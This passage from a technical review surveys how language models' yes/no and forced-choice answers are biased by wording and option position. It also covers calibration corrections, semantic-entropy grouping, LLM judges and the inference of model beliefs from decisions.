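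Let m = −0.3 and s = 0.2. At a stance of zero, p₊ is 18% and p₋ is 82%, so b is −0.64. At a stance of 0.9, p₊ is 95% and p₋ is nearly 100%, so b is only about −0.04. The model would therefore look unbiased if it were tested on questions where it has strong leanings.

Huang found both kinds of near-zero result. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had an estimated word offset of −0.03, and 17 of its 18 dilemmas were close enough for a bias to show. Gemini 3 Flash had only three close dilemmas. Its small contrast hid a pull towards "no" and an opposing pull towards the first option, and the fit could estimate both only roughly.

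Huang tested the method by using the fit for Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict the model's biases on ten new dilemmas before reading its yes/no answers. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. Predictions for single dilemmas were poor (correlation 0.20), so the fit predicts a model's average behaviour better than its answer to a given question.

Comparisons between models may be more stable than individual scores. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible options and measured how often each model chose the option that represented a particular cultural value. Changing the test conditions shifted scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures. The conditions did not include replacing "yes" and "no" with other labels.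 Huang found that the answer words strongly affected some models and hardly affected others, so a ranking that stays the same across topics could still depend on the words.

### Reasoning changes the biases

Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers moved the yes/no contrast towards zero in several Claude models, by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. This might be expected, because the answer word then follows an argument.

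The improvement did not extend to every bias. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the maximum reasoning setting reduced the position term from −0.13 to −0.02 but had no detectable effect on the word term. Huang collected the maximum-setting answers about two weeks after the others, so a change in the hosted model may have contributed. In GPT-5.4-mini, the yes/no contrast rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting, then fell to +0.11 at the high setting.

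As reasoning increased, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22. This improvement was not visible in its yes/no contrast, which hardly changed.

The reasoning setting a researcher requests is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99.1% of trials and Luna wrote none in 60.5%. Sonnet 4.6 had an allowance of 8,000 tokens and used a median of seven. A study that labels its results "with reasoning" but doesn't report the amount may in practice have measured the model without reasoning.

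### More "no" answers, but compared with what?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share people's tendency in surveys to agree with a statement whatever it asserts. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version asked the model to choose between two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Three others asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed. A fifth version began "Don't you agree". Unlike Huang's questions, these have correct answers, but Braun was mainly interested in how the wording changed the models' answers.

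On the English questions, all five models answered "no" in the yes/no version more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version. The increase ranged from 31% to 203%. Four of the five also answered "no" more often than that baseline in the "disagree" version, where "no" means the opposite. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" regardless of what it implies. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

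The result for "disagree" depends on the baseline. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means choosing "valid", the first option, so the right baseline is how often the model chose the first option in the neutral version. The table gives the share of English answers that amounted to choosing the first option, which we calculated from Braun's counts. The last column applies Huang's formula for b to the "agree" and "disagree" versions.

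| Model | Neutral version | "Yes" to "agree" | "No" to "disagree" | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.9% | 67.1% | 41.0% | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 79.7% | 41.7% | 21.6% | +0.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 87.9% | 75.3% | 47.3% | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1% | 38.0% | 7.9% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 41.8% | 43.5% | −0.02 |

A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one of two opposite questions, so half its answers would be "yes". By this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" 63% of the time.

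The neutral version is also an unreliable baseline, because the option that later became "yes" always came first. A preference for the first option would inflate its share and make every other version look tilted towards the second. Braun's data show that rewording a question changes many answers, but not that there is a general preference for "no".

The same ambiguity affects research on omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a friend can put an injured deer out of its suffering. The first version asks whether to have the friend kill the deer, and the second asks whether to stop the friend, who is about to kill it. Answering "no" to both means doing nothing both times, although the deer lives in the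 first case and dies in the second. The share of double "no" answers ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

Lee and colleagues count all of them as omission bias. But inaction is always "no" in this design, so a model that tends to answer "no", as Huang found Sonnet 4.5 does, would score high even without preferring inaction. Having the model choose between two described actions, or swapping the labels, would help distinguish a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no".

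Their selection of scenarios also raised the rate of double refusals. They kept scenarios on which a model took opposite sides when prompted to answer as five different kinds of moral philosopher. Double refusals averaged about 30% on these scenarios and 12% on a sample of the rejected ones, which fits Huang's finding that biases show most on close questions.

### Indifference under forced choice

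A model that must answer "yes" or "no" cannot report that it has no preference, or that its answer depends on details the question leaves out. In *Mind the Gap* (not the tokenization study of the same title), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and security, should take priority when they conflict. The models could also answer that both values mattered equally or that it depended. Individual models gave one of these neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons.

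A forced choice would have turned each of those answers into a preference. "Equal" expresses indifference, while "it depends" may hide firm preferences that differ from case to case. Either way, a general question gives the model little reason to choose one value over the other, so a slight bias toward a word or position can determine its choice.

Mahajan and colleagues also had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 detailed scenarios. They ranked 16 values by how often the chosen actions supported them, then compared this ranking with the one from the models' answers to general questions about values. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when both tasks forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the general questions allowed neutral answers and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. Much of the apparent conflict between the model's stated values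 and its choices had come from comparisons in which it had no clear preference.

When the scenarios allowed neutral answers as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models gave so many neutral answers that few decisive choices remained, and a ranking built from a few choices is unreliable, so the low correlations need not mean that the models' values were inconsistent.

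Offering neutral options can also inflate the rate of neutral answers. These options came third and fourth in every prompt, after the two values or actions, so a preference for late options or for the letters C and D would raise the rate. The instruction also matters. Huang's models named a course of action in nearly all their free-text replies, but at least some of those prompts told them they had to decide.

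## Can the effect be corrected while the words are kept?

Huang's method of separating a model's stance from its pull towards a word requires asking every question in several forms. Asking each question once and adjusting the result takes fewer queries. Researchers developed most of these adjustments between 2021 and 2023, on masked models and early generative ones, to build better classifiers from few examples. They therefore judged an adjustment by whether it raised accuracy. With two answers, accuracy depends only on the sign of δ, so these tests provide little evidence about whether a corrected δ has the right size.

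### Dividing by the answer prior

The simplest repair is to measure the answer prior and divide by it. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review with their labels, then "N/A" where the next review should have been. The model put 61.8% on "Positive", although "N/A" is no reason to prefer either label. Their remedy, contextual calibration, rescales the probabilities so that such an input comes out even. If p(a | x) is the probability of answer a's word after the real question, and p(a | ∅) its probability after the same prompt with a content-free input, then

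q(a | x) = p(a | x) / p(a | ∅)

and the answer with the larger q wins. In matrix form, this multiplies the vector of answer probabilities by a diagonal matrix with entries 1 / p(a | ∅). In practice, Zhao and colleagues average p(a | ∅) over three inputs: "N/A", a marker for a missing word, and an empty string.

The invented model from before gives "yes" a probability of 0.20 and "no" 0.30. Suppose it gives them 0.10 and 0.30 on a content-free prompt. Dividing each probability by its content-free value gives 0.20/0.10 = 2 for "yes" and 0.30/0.30 = 1 for "no", so the corrected answer is "yes". In log-odds, the prior is δ₀ = log(0.10/0.30) = −1.10, and subtracting it from the original −0.41 gives +0.69. This raises the projected probability of "yes" from 40% to 67%.

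The gains could be large. When the largest GPT-3 sorted news stories into four topics without any examples, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9%.

Holtzman and colleagues divide by a different prior. Their score, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, uses a short cue from the task in place of a content-free input:

PMI(a | x) = log [ p(a | x) / p(a | cue) ]

For "The bar closed because", the cue is "because". This score was best or joint best on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets, depending on which GPT-2 or GPT-3 model was used. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on an easier set from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many correct answers in the easier set were stock phrases, so their high prior had been helping the model pick them. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the change in accuracy ranged from −5.0 to +1.5 percentage points.

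Holtzman and colleagues present the score as a remedy for surface-form competition, but it works as one only under a condition. Let A(x) be the total probability of all replies that mean yes, and s(x) the share of it that falls on the word "yes". Then

p(yes | x) / p(yes | cue) = [A(x) / A(cue)] × [s(x) / s(cue)]

The effect of wording cancels only if the share is the same with and without the question. A difficult question that shifts probability from "yes" to "probably" breaks this condition.

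Even when the condition holds, the corrected score is a different quantity from δ. In the invented model, "yes" had a third of the affirmative probability and "no" three quarters of the negative. If those shares also hold on the content-free prompt, the full sets of affirmative and negative replies to it have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40. The full-set δ is then +0.41 on the question and −0.29 on the content-free prompt, and the difference is again +0.69. The correction has removed the model's general leaning along with the effect of wording, so the result measures how far the question moved the model, not which answer it favours overall. If a model rejects most proposals because it is cautious, the division removes the effect of that caution together with any habit of writing "no".

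### When the empty prompt gives the wrong prior

An input without content can still favour one answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested contextual calibration on Google's PaLM 2 with QNLI, a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the two texts matched, and the model leaned towards saying that one followed from the other. Dividing the model's answer probabilities by those it gave for "N/A" lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%. Replacing "N/A" with random words from the dataset gave 65.6%, still worse than no correction.

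The same problem can arise with opinions. If a prompt asks "Do you approve of N/A?", "no" is a sensible reply, because there is nothing to approve of. Dividing by the probability of that reply would push every real answer towards "yes".

Accuracy also depends on the choice of filler. In one film-review test by Zhao and colleagues, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the filler and 79.4% with "the man." On news topics, "N/A" did better than "the man." A researcher cannot tell which filler gives the right prior without correct answers to check against.

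Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, show that an empty prompt can also give the right direction but underestimate the size. They tried 20 pairs of label words on five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 write one token at a time, while the other three are diffusion models, which fill in several blanks at once over repeated passes. With some pairs, a model gave nearly every text the same label. When the labels were "yes" and "no" and the prompt held eight examples, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 wrote "yes" for nearly all 200 texts. With "strong" and "weak", all five models did the task properly.

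At that prompt length, Guo and Yuan found 45 combinations of model and word pair in which the log-odds had collapsed in this way. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. A variant of the Holtzman score, which used the same text without the examples as its reference, repaired four. A prior measured without examples matched the direction of collapse in 73% of cases. In the most severe cases, contextual calibration never worked when the content-free prior made up less than 55% of the average log-odds, but it worked in four cases out of five when the prior made up 80% or more. The rest of the bias arose only when the model processed real texts along with the examples, so an empty prompt could not reveal it.

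Measuring a separate prior for every question would track such changes, but *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that this soon takes a lot of computation. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another correction, which adjusts each label's probability for its number of tokens during calibration. Guo and Yuan applied this to 15 collapsed cases and repaired none, so unequal length was probably not the cause.

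### Real questions as the reference

Batch calibration replaces the empty prompt with the average over a batch of real questions. For M questions x₁ to x_M, the corrected answer score is

S′(a | x) = S(a | x) − [ S(a | x₁) + … + S(a | x_M) ] / M

With two answers, batch calibration subtracts the batch's average δ from each question's δ. It needs no labels, and about ten questions were enough in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Over 13 tasks, the smaller PaLM 2 averaged 66.2% accuracy without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. For the larger model, the figures were 75.2%, 77.8% and 81.1%. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the label words on one task with unconventional pairs such as emoji, uncorrected accuracy varied widely, and batch calibration recovered most of the loss.

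It also did best on the collapsed cases of Guo and Yuan. It brought all 45 back to a roughly even split between the labels, as expected, because subtracting the average tends to put half the questions on each side of zero. Accuracy recovered in 36 of them, which is stronger evidence that the correction works. In those cases, the log-odds still distinguished the texts, but a constant offset had hidden the difference.

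However, the average also reflects the model's real answers. Suppose four proposals have δ values of −2.0, −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5. Their average is −1.25, and subtracting it gives −0.75, −0.25, +0.25 and +0.75. If the model really does reject all four proposals, the correction wrongly turns two rejections into approvals. Guo and Yuan used test sets with equal numbers of each label, where an even split is the right result. The right answers to a set of moral or political questions may not split evenly.

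*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) avoids this problem by averaging over 100 questions with known answers, chosen so that each answer is correct equally often. The paper tests 12 models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Falcon3 families. The table shows some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with changes in percentage points. The first two tasks have yes-or-no answers and the third has lettered options.

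| Task and version | Uncorrected accuracy | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Reading comprehension, instruction-tuned | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Everyday knowledge, base | 65.9% | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| Everyday knowledge, instruction-tuned | 75.0% | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| MMLU social science, base | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
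| MMLU social science, instruction-tuned | 72.6% | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Instruction tuning had already removed much of what the corrections could fix. But a correction that raises accuracy only slightly may still have changed δ considerably, because δ can shift without changing sign.

Opinion questions have no known correct answers, so a researcher would have to estimate the correction on factual questions and transfer it. Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether corrections transfer, counting a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Between datasets with the same answer format, 22% of transfers succeeded. The rate was 10% both between models of the same family and between prompt formats. A correction measured on arithmetic or reading questions is therefore a poor basis for correcting answers about assisted dying.

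Asking about each proposal with both "approve" and "oppose" would give a balanced batch, but it has the same drawback as Huang's design. The subtraction would also remove any verdict attachment along with the bias towards a word, so we couldn't tell which had been present.

All these corrections need token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Bhatt and Ivanova also tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters. The corrections still ignore the probability that a model gives to replies other than the two answer words. If a model nearly always begins its reply with "It depends", they adjust the ratio between two words that it would hardly ever write.

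### More words for each answer

Summing over more verbalizers for each answer captures some of that discarded probability. Some researchers take the extra words from databases of related terms, and others have a program search the vocabulary for words that fit labelled examples.

A larger set of answer words reduces surface-form competition, but the result then depends on how well the set covers each answer. In the invented model, the affirmative replies have a total probability of 0.60 and the negative ones 0.40. Comparing affirmative words that total 0.40 with "no" alone, at 0.30, gives a δ of +0.29. Comparing "yes" alone, at 0.20, with negative words that total 0.38 gives a δ of −0.64. The two choices produce opposite answers even though every word in them is a correct synonym. A larger set also doesn't remove the words' priors, and it adds a prior for each new word.

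Automatic search for answer words does not remove the need for human judgement when examples are scarce. In *Prototypical Verbalizer for Prompt-based Few-shot Tuning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa, a masked model, to sort news stories into four topics with one labelled story per topic. Accuracy was 76.7% with words chosen by hand and 41.5% with words found by search. Combining the two lists gave 51.8%, much lower than the hand-chosen words alone.

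### A trained vector in place of a word

The next step is to give up words in the scoring rule. A soft verbalizer keeps the dot product with the hidden state h but replaces the stored vector w_yes with a vector u_yes learned from labelled examples, and does the same for every other answer:

P(a | x) = exp(uₐ · h) / [ exp(u₁ · h) + … + exp(uₖ · h) ]

A prototypical verbalizer compares the hidden state with a learned centre for each class. Cui and colleagues take h at the blank the model would fill, multiply it by a trained matrix W to get a shorter vector v = Wh, and measure the cosine of the angle between v and each centre c:

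P(a | x) = exp cos(v, cₐ) / [ exp cos(v, c₁) + … + exp cos(v, cₖ) ]

Training adjusts W and the centres so that examples of one class lie close together, near their own centre and far from other classes. If v has a cosine of 0.8 with the centre for yes and 0.3 with the centre for no, the log-odds are 0.5 and the probability of yes is 62%. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the probability in a two-class problem can never exceed 88%, so these probabilities are not comparable with those computed from answer words.

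The table gives the accuracy of each method on the news task.

| Labelled stories per topic | Hand-chosen words | Searched words | Soft verbalizer | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 41.5% | 49.8% | 64.2% |
| 2 | 81.1% | 65.8% | 56.4% | 77.3% |
| 4 | 84.7% | 77.4% | 74.4% | 81.7% |
| 16 | 84.7% | 83.4% | 80.6% | 84.5% |

Prototypes did better than the other two automatic methods throughout, but they needed 16 labelled examples per topic to match words that a person had written. Those words reached 75.1% with no labelled examples.

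Cui and colleagues obtained these figures after training the models further on the task, so the figures do not describe what the original model would have answered. In a separate test, they left the model unchanged and added prototypes, built from one example per class, to the hand-chosen words. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 78.3% on a set with 14 topics, and from 75.1% to 76.3% on the news stories.

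Prototypes remove the effects of word frequency, synonyms and tokenization from the score. The wording of the prompt still matters, because it affects the hidden state. The labelled examples now define each class. This works for news topics, because people can agree on which stories are about sport. For a model's opinion, someone would first have to establish which of its hidden states go with approval. If the labels come from the model's own "yes" and "no" answers, any bias in those answers passes into the prototypes.

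### Clusters that start from the class names

Cho, Kim and Lee (2023), in *CELDA*, do without labelled examples by having the model produce the first labels itself. They ran their method mainly on T5, a model with up to 11 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. The model fills a blank after each unlabelled text. Summed verbalizer probabilities, with words based on the class names, give the text a provisional label.
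2. A clustering program groups the texts by their hidden states, to which Cho and colleagues attach the verbalizer probabilities. There are 16 clusters per class, or 64 per class when there are only two classes.
3. The program discards clusters with very mixed labels. In the remaining clusters, it drops texts whose label differs from the majority.
4. The remaining texts serve to fit a linear discriminant, which relabels the whole collection. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat until few labels change.

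The discriminant computes the mean μₐ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the vectors spread around those means. It assigns a vector h to the class with the smallest distance

dₐ = (h − μₐ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₐ)

Cho and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than competing methods that also lacked labelled texts, and that it came closer to the accuracy of a discriminant trained on the correct labels.

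The method corrects scattered errors but not systematic ones. If 95 of 100 similar texts have the label "positive" and five have "negative", the method drops the five and relabels them later. But a cluster in which every text has the same wrong label looks perfectly reliable, so the error remains. If the prior for the word "no" is so high that every text is first labeled "no", the discriminant has no example of "yes" to learn from. The final distance formula does not use the verbalizers as words, but they supplied the first labels, and the discriminant still has their probabilities among its inputs.

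## Can the answer be inferred from free text or from many choices?

Two other approaches, unlike the clusters of Cho and colleagues, need only the text a model writes, so they also work with commercial services that don't provide probabilities. In the first, researchers let the model reply freely and then classify its reply. In the second, they ask it to make many related decisions and infer the degree of belief that best explains them together.

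### Grouping replies by meaning

A model that is equally likely to write "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" has no doubt about the capital, only about the phrasing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, wanted a measure of uncertainty that ignores such differences. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several replies to the same question.
2. Put two replies in one group if each entails the other, meaning that a reader could infer either one from the other.
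3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

If p(c | x) is the total for group c, the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = − Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

with the sum running over all groups. It is zero when every reply means the same thing and grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. With the first two grouped, the totals are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.33.

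A small language model trained to recognise entailment sorts the replies into groups. Its input includes the question before each reply, because "Paris" is not a claim by itself. The program compares each new reply with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues checked the classifier against 300 replies they had labelled by hand. It was 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% accurate on questions about a passage.

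Semantic entropy measures how unsure a model is, but the group totals also show what it answers. They work like answer scores that include every surface form in the sample, and nobody has to list the forms beforehand. In the invented model from earlier, "Probably" and "I think so" would join "yes", and the affirmative total would approach 0.60.

Long replies can distort the totals, because any particular long text has a tiny probability. Suppose that one of 20 sampled replies is a bare "No" with probability 0.05, and the other 19 are different affirmative paragraphs with probability 10⁻²⁰ each. Adding and rescaling these probabilities assigns almost all the weight to "no", although 95% of the replies were affirmative. Discrete semantic entropy, a variant described in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025), avoids this by using the share of replies with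 each meaning, and it needs no token probabilities.

Counting replies can require large samples. Although Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 replies were often enough to measure uncertainty well, 20 are too few to reliably distinguish a 60% share of affirmative replies from an even split, because the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. An answer with a probability of 1% has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 replies. Counting also misses information that the model encodes but hardly ever writes, such as the correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues could not obtain in 1,000 attempts.

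The grouping is sometimes wrong. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groups with a human rater's, using three measures on which 1 means perfect agreement. An entailment classifier, a larger language model and a method based on embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) scored between 0.60 and 0.89.

One cause is that mutual entailment is a strict requirement. In an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), the classifier separated two correct accounts of what happens to heated ice because they presented the information in a different order. Extra detail in one reply can have the same effect. The paper proposes measuring the similarity of the replies' embeddings instead. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) goes further and groups replies by the distances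 between their embeddings. However, "the clause is valid" and "the clause is not valid" share a topic and nearly all their words, and a method that grouped them for that reason would merge opposite answers to a yes-or-no question.

Grouping replies by mutual entailment usually divides opinions too finely. "Yes, because it would end his suffering" and "Yes, if two doctors agree" do not entail each other, but both would count as yes in a survey. Someone has to decide whether the condition in the second reply makes it a different answer.

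### A second model as judge

Huang fixed the answer categories beforehand and had a second model sort the replies into them. The model under test read a moral dilemma and its two possible courses of action, then stated its decision in its own words. It received no rating scale, yes-or-no choice or lettered options. The second model recorded whether each reply chose the cost-benefit option, chose the rule-based option or made no clear commitment, and it recorded refusals separately.

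The experiment covered 21 of the 23 configurations and produced 23,035 replies. Judges from two model families both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of them. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both families scored, with a kappa of 0.985 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed to a course, and the judges never assigned opposite courses to any of the 22,471 replies that both considered committed.

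Huang also tested the judges for response biases. Changing the order of their options, giving them neutral labels and repeating the judgments reversed none of the committed verdicts. This fits the earlier finding that response biases matter most on close questions. Although a judge chooses between fixed labels, it can easily classify a reply such as "I would not push him", even though the dilemma is hard for the model under test.

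High agreement shows that the judges are consistent, but both could still misread a reply in the same way. One judge family came from a company that also made several of the tested models. Huang did the human check alone, without seeing the judges' labels, and covered only difficult cases. In that check, the direction of committed replies was similarly stable, but the judgment of whether a reply committed at all was less stable.

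The stance computed from the free-text verdicts also matched the other measurements fairly well. Across dilemmas, its median correlation was 0.87 with the rating-scale stance and 0.87 with the stance from the balanced yes-or-no questions. A correlation of 0.87 means that one measure accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the other. Correlation does not detect a constant difference between measures, so it would stay the same if free text moved a model 0.3 towards the cost-benefit option on every dilemma.

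Free text removes the effect of answer words on the model under test, but the researcher still chooses the categories. If the model prefers a third course, or supports one course only under certain conditions, its reply must still be classified as one of the two verdicts or as uncommitted. The categories also do not record how strongly the model favours its choice in a single reply. The prompt can still influence the decision because it must describe one course before the other.

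### A belief inferred from many decisions

A single reply, even if carefully classified, may reflect how the researcher asked. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore treat every output as a noisy sign of the model's belief. They assume that in each case the model has a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, that some event is true. If this assumption is useful, an observer who estimates z from some of the outputs should be able to predict the rest.

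They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease;
- whether a certain player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a game in which players have hidden roles;
- whether one version of a social science experiment produced a higher average result than the other.

Each case had 16 outputs, collected in separate requests. Three reported likelihood directly, as a probability, a choice among five ranges, and a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision was requested without further instructions. The other 12 came from presenting the same four choices in three ways: as a probability above which to act, as a bet, and as a pair of costs for the two kinds of error.

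The three versions are equivalent for anyone who maximises the expected result. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient is ill, which has probability p, and loses one point otherwise. The bet is worth taking when pr > 1 − p, or p > 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, the threshold is 20%. The matching instructions are to screen when the probability of illness is at least 20%, or to treat a missed illness as four times as bad as an unnecessary test.

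The link between z and a decision is logistic. For decision j,

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

where aⱼ = 1 means acting, logit(p) is log[p/(1 − p)], and βⱼ must be positive. A higher z therefore always makes acting more likely. The value of βⱼ determines how sharply the decision changes with z, and the model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. A separate formula sets the scale by requiring the stated probability to equal z on average.

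For a decision with a threshold of 20% and β = 3, α must be 4.16. The model then acts 83% of the time at z = 0.30 and 8% of the time at z = 0.10. Huang's formula for yes-or-no answers has the same logistic shape, but uses a stance measured on a rating scale instead of a hidden z.

A constant bias towards one option does little harm in this model, because αⱼ absorbs it. In the kidney-disease decisions, option A always meant screening the patient or taking the bet. A preference for the letter A would lower the fitted threshold, but the language model would still choose A more often in more worrying cases. For the same reason, the fit cannot separate a preference for the letter A from a readiness to screen.

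The test is also meaningful only if the link between the hidden number and the model's behaviour is simple. Without restrictions on the link, one real number could encode any behaviour, so every model would appear to have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder tried more flexible curves and two hidden numbers per case, but neither detectably improved the predictions.

### Predicting the outputs left out

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on most of the cases and kept 20% for testing. For each test case, they estimated z from the three likelihood reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They measured success by concordance, the chance that the prediction puts two cases in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing.

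For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variance. The strongest models' decisions switched almost cleanly as z crossed a threshold. Less capable models did much worse. Their decisions became more likely as z rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

A harder test asked for predictions about a kind of question that the fit had never included. For this, all decisions shared the same α and β, and the formula used the instructed threshold τⱼ directly:

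logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

The researchers fitted it on two of the three ways of presenting a choice, on two of the three domains, or both, and predicted the third in each case. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models, explaining roughly 60 to 80% of the variance, but for weaker models they were much less accurate than in the first test.

The thresholds explain part of this difference. GPT-5.6 Terra switched from not acting to acting close to the instructed probability. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the presentation, and often needed a higher z to take a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Such a model might put an event at 60% and still decline a bet worth taking at any probability above 33%. Its decisions can still rise and fall with a single z, in which case the presentation changes the threshold but not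 which cases the model considers more likely.

These results cover only cases where the model gave a readable answer to all 16 prompts. Most models did so in nearly every case, but Llama 3.1 70B did so in only 63% of the Werewolf cases.

### Asking for a number

Sixteen prompts per case are expensive, so Smolin and Wilder also tested how much a researcher loses by asking only for a probability. They compared how far two predictions rose above guessing, one from the stated probability alone and one from all the other outputs:

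share recovered = (C_number − 0.5) / (C_all − 0.5)

Here C is concordance. If all the outputs together reach 0.90 and the number alone reaches 0.87, the share is 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. The share was above 90% for the best models.

This partly supports the obvious method of asking the model what it thinks. A model that states a probability doesn't have to choose between "yes" and "no", and in these experiments it wrote out its reasoning before giving the number. In capable models, the number contained most of the information that could be inferred from the other outputs, but in weak models it contained much less of it.

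However, concordance depends only on the order of the cases. A model that always stated half the probability on which it acted would rank them just as well, so high concordance does not mean that a model that says "30%" acts on a probability of 30%. The questions in all three domains were also factual, and the prompts gave the models no reason to hide their estimates. A stated opinion on a sensitive topic could be a much worse guide to behaviour.

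Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, then checked two conditions that should hold if the stated probability is the belief behind the decision. First, once the stated probability is known, the decision should give no further information about the truth. If a model gives every patient in a group a 30% chance of illness but diagnoses illness more often in those who turn out to be ill, its decisions draw on information that the stated probability leaves out. Second, a higher stated probability should shift decisions towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill.

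Both conditions are necessary. An agent that states random numbers and acts at random meets the first, because its actions reveal nothing about anyone's health. Yamin and colleagues prove that when both hold, the results are indistinguishable from those of some nearly rational agent that believes the stated probability. The proof does not require the researcher to know the agent's goals.

The experiment covered four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. For each task, four model settings judged 200 cases five times each, and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model setting and task failed the first condition. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers predicted each patient's true state from the stated probability alone, then added the model's decision as a second predictor and calculated how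 much the squared error fell.

| Model | Average fall in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

Some failures made no practical difference. For example, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed the test on diabetes, but its decisions reduced the error by 0.00%. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met the second condition, and only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated it.

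These failures are compatible with the finding that one number recovers most of the predictive performance. If a model reports its belief with random error, its decision will contain extra information about that belief, and so about the patient. The first condition then fails even though a single belief guides both outputs. Smolin and Wilder allow for such noise. After they controlled for the z inferred from all 16 outputs, the remaining dependence between decisions and the truth was small for highly capable models, below 5% on their scale. The two studies used different models and mostly different tasks, so noise may not explain the whole difference.

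Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. The probability of illness should equal the average of its probabilities with and without another symptom, weighted by how likely that symptom is. The models usually violated this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the true frequencies, and no model did best on every task. Stated probabilities can therefore predict a model's decisions well even when they break the rules of probability.

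### Asking for a reason

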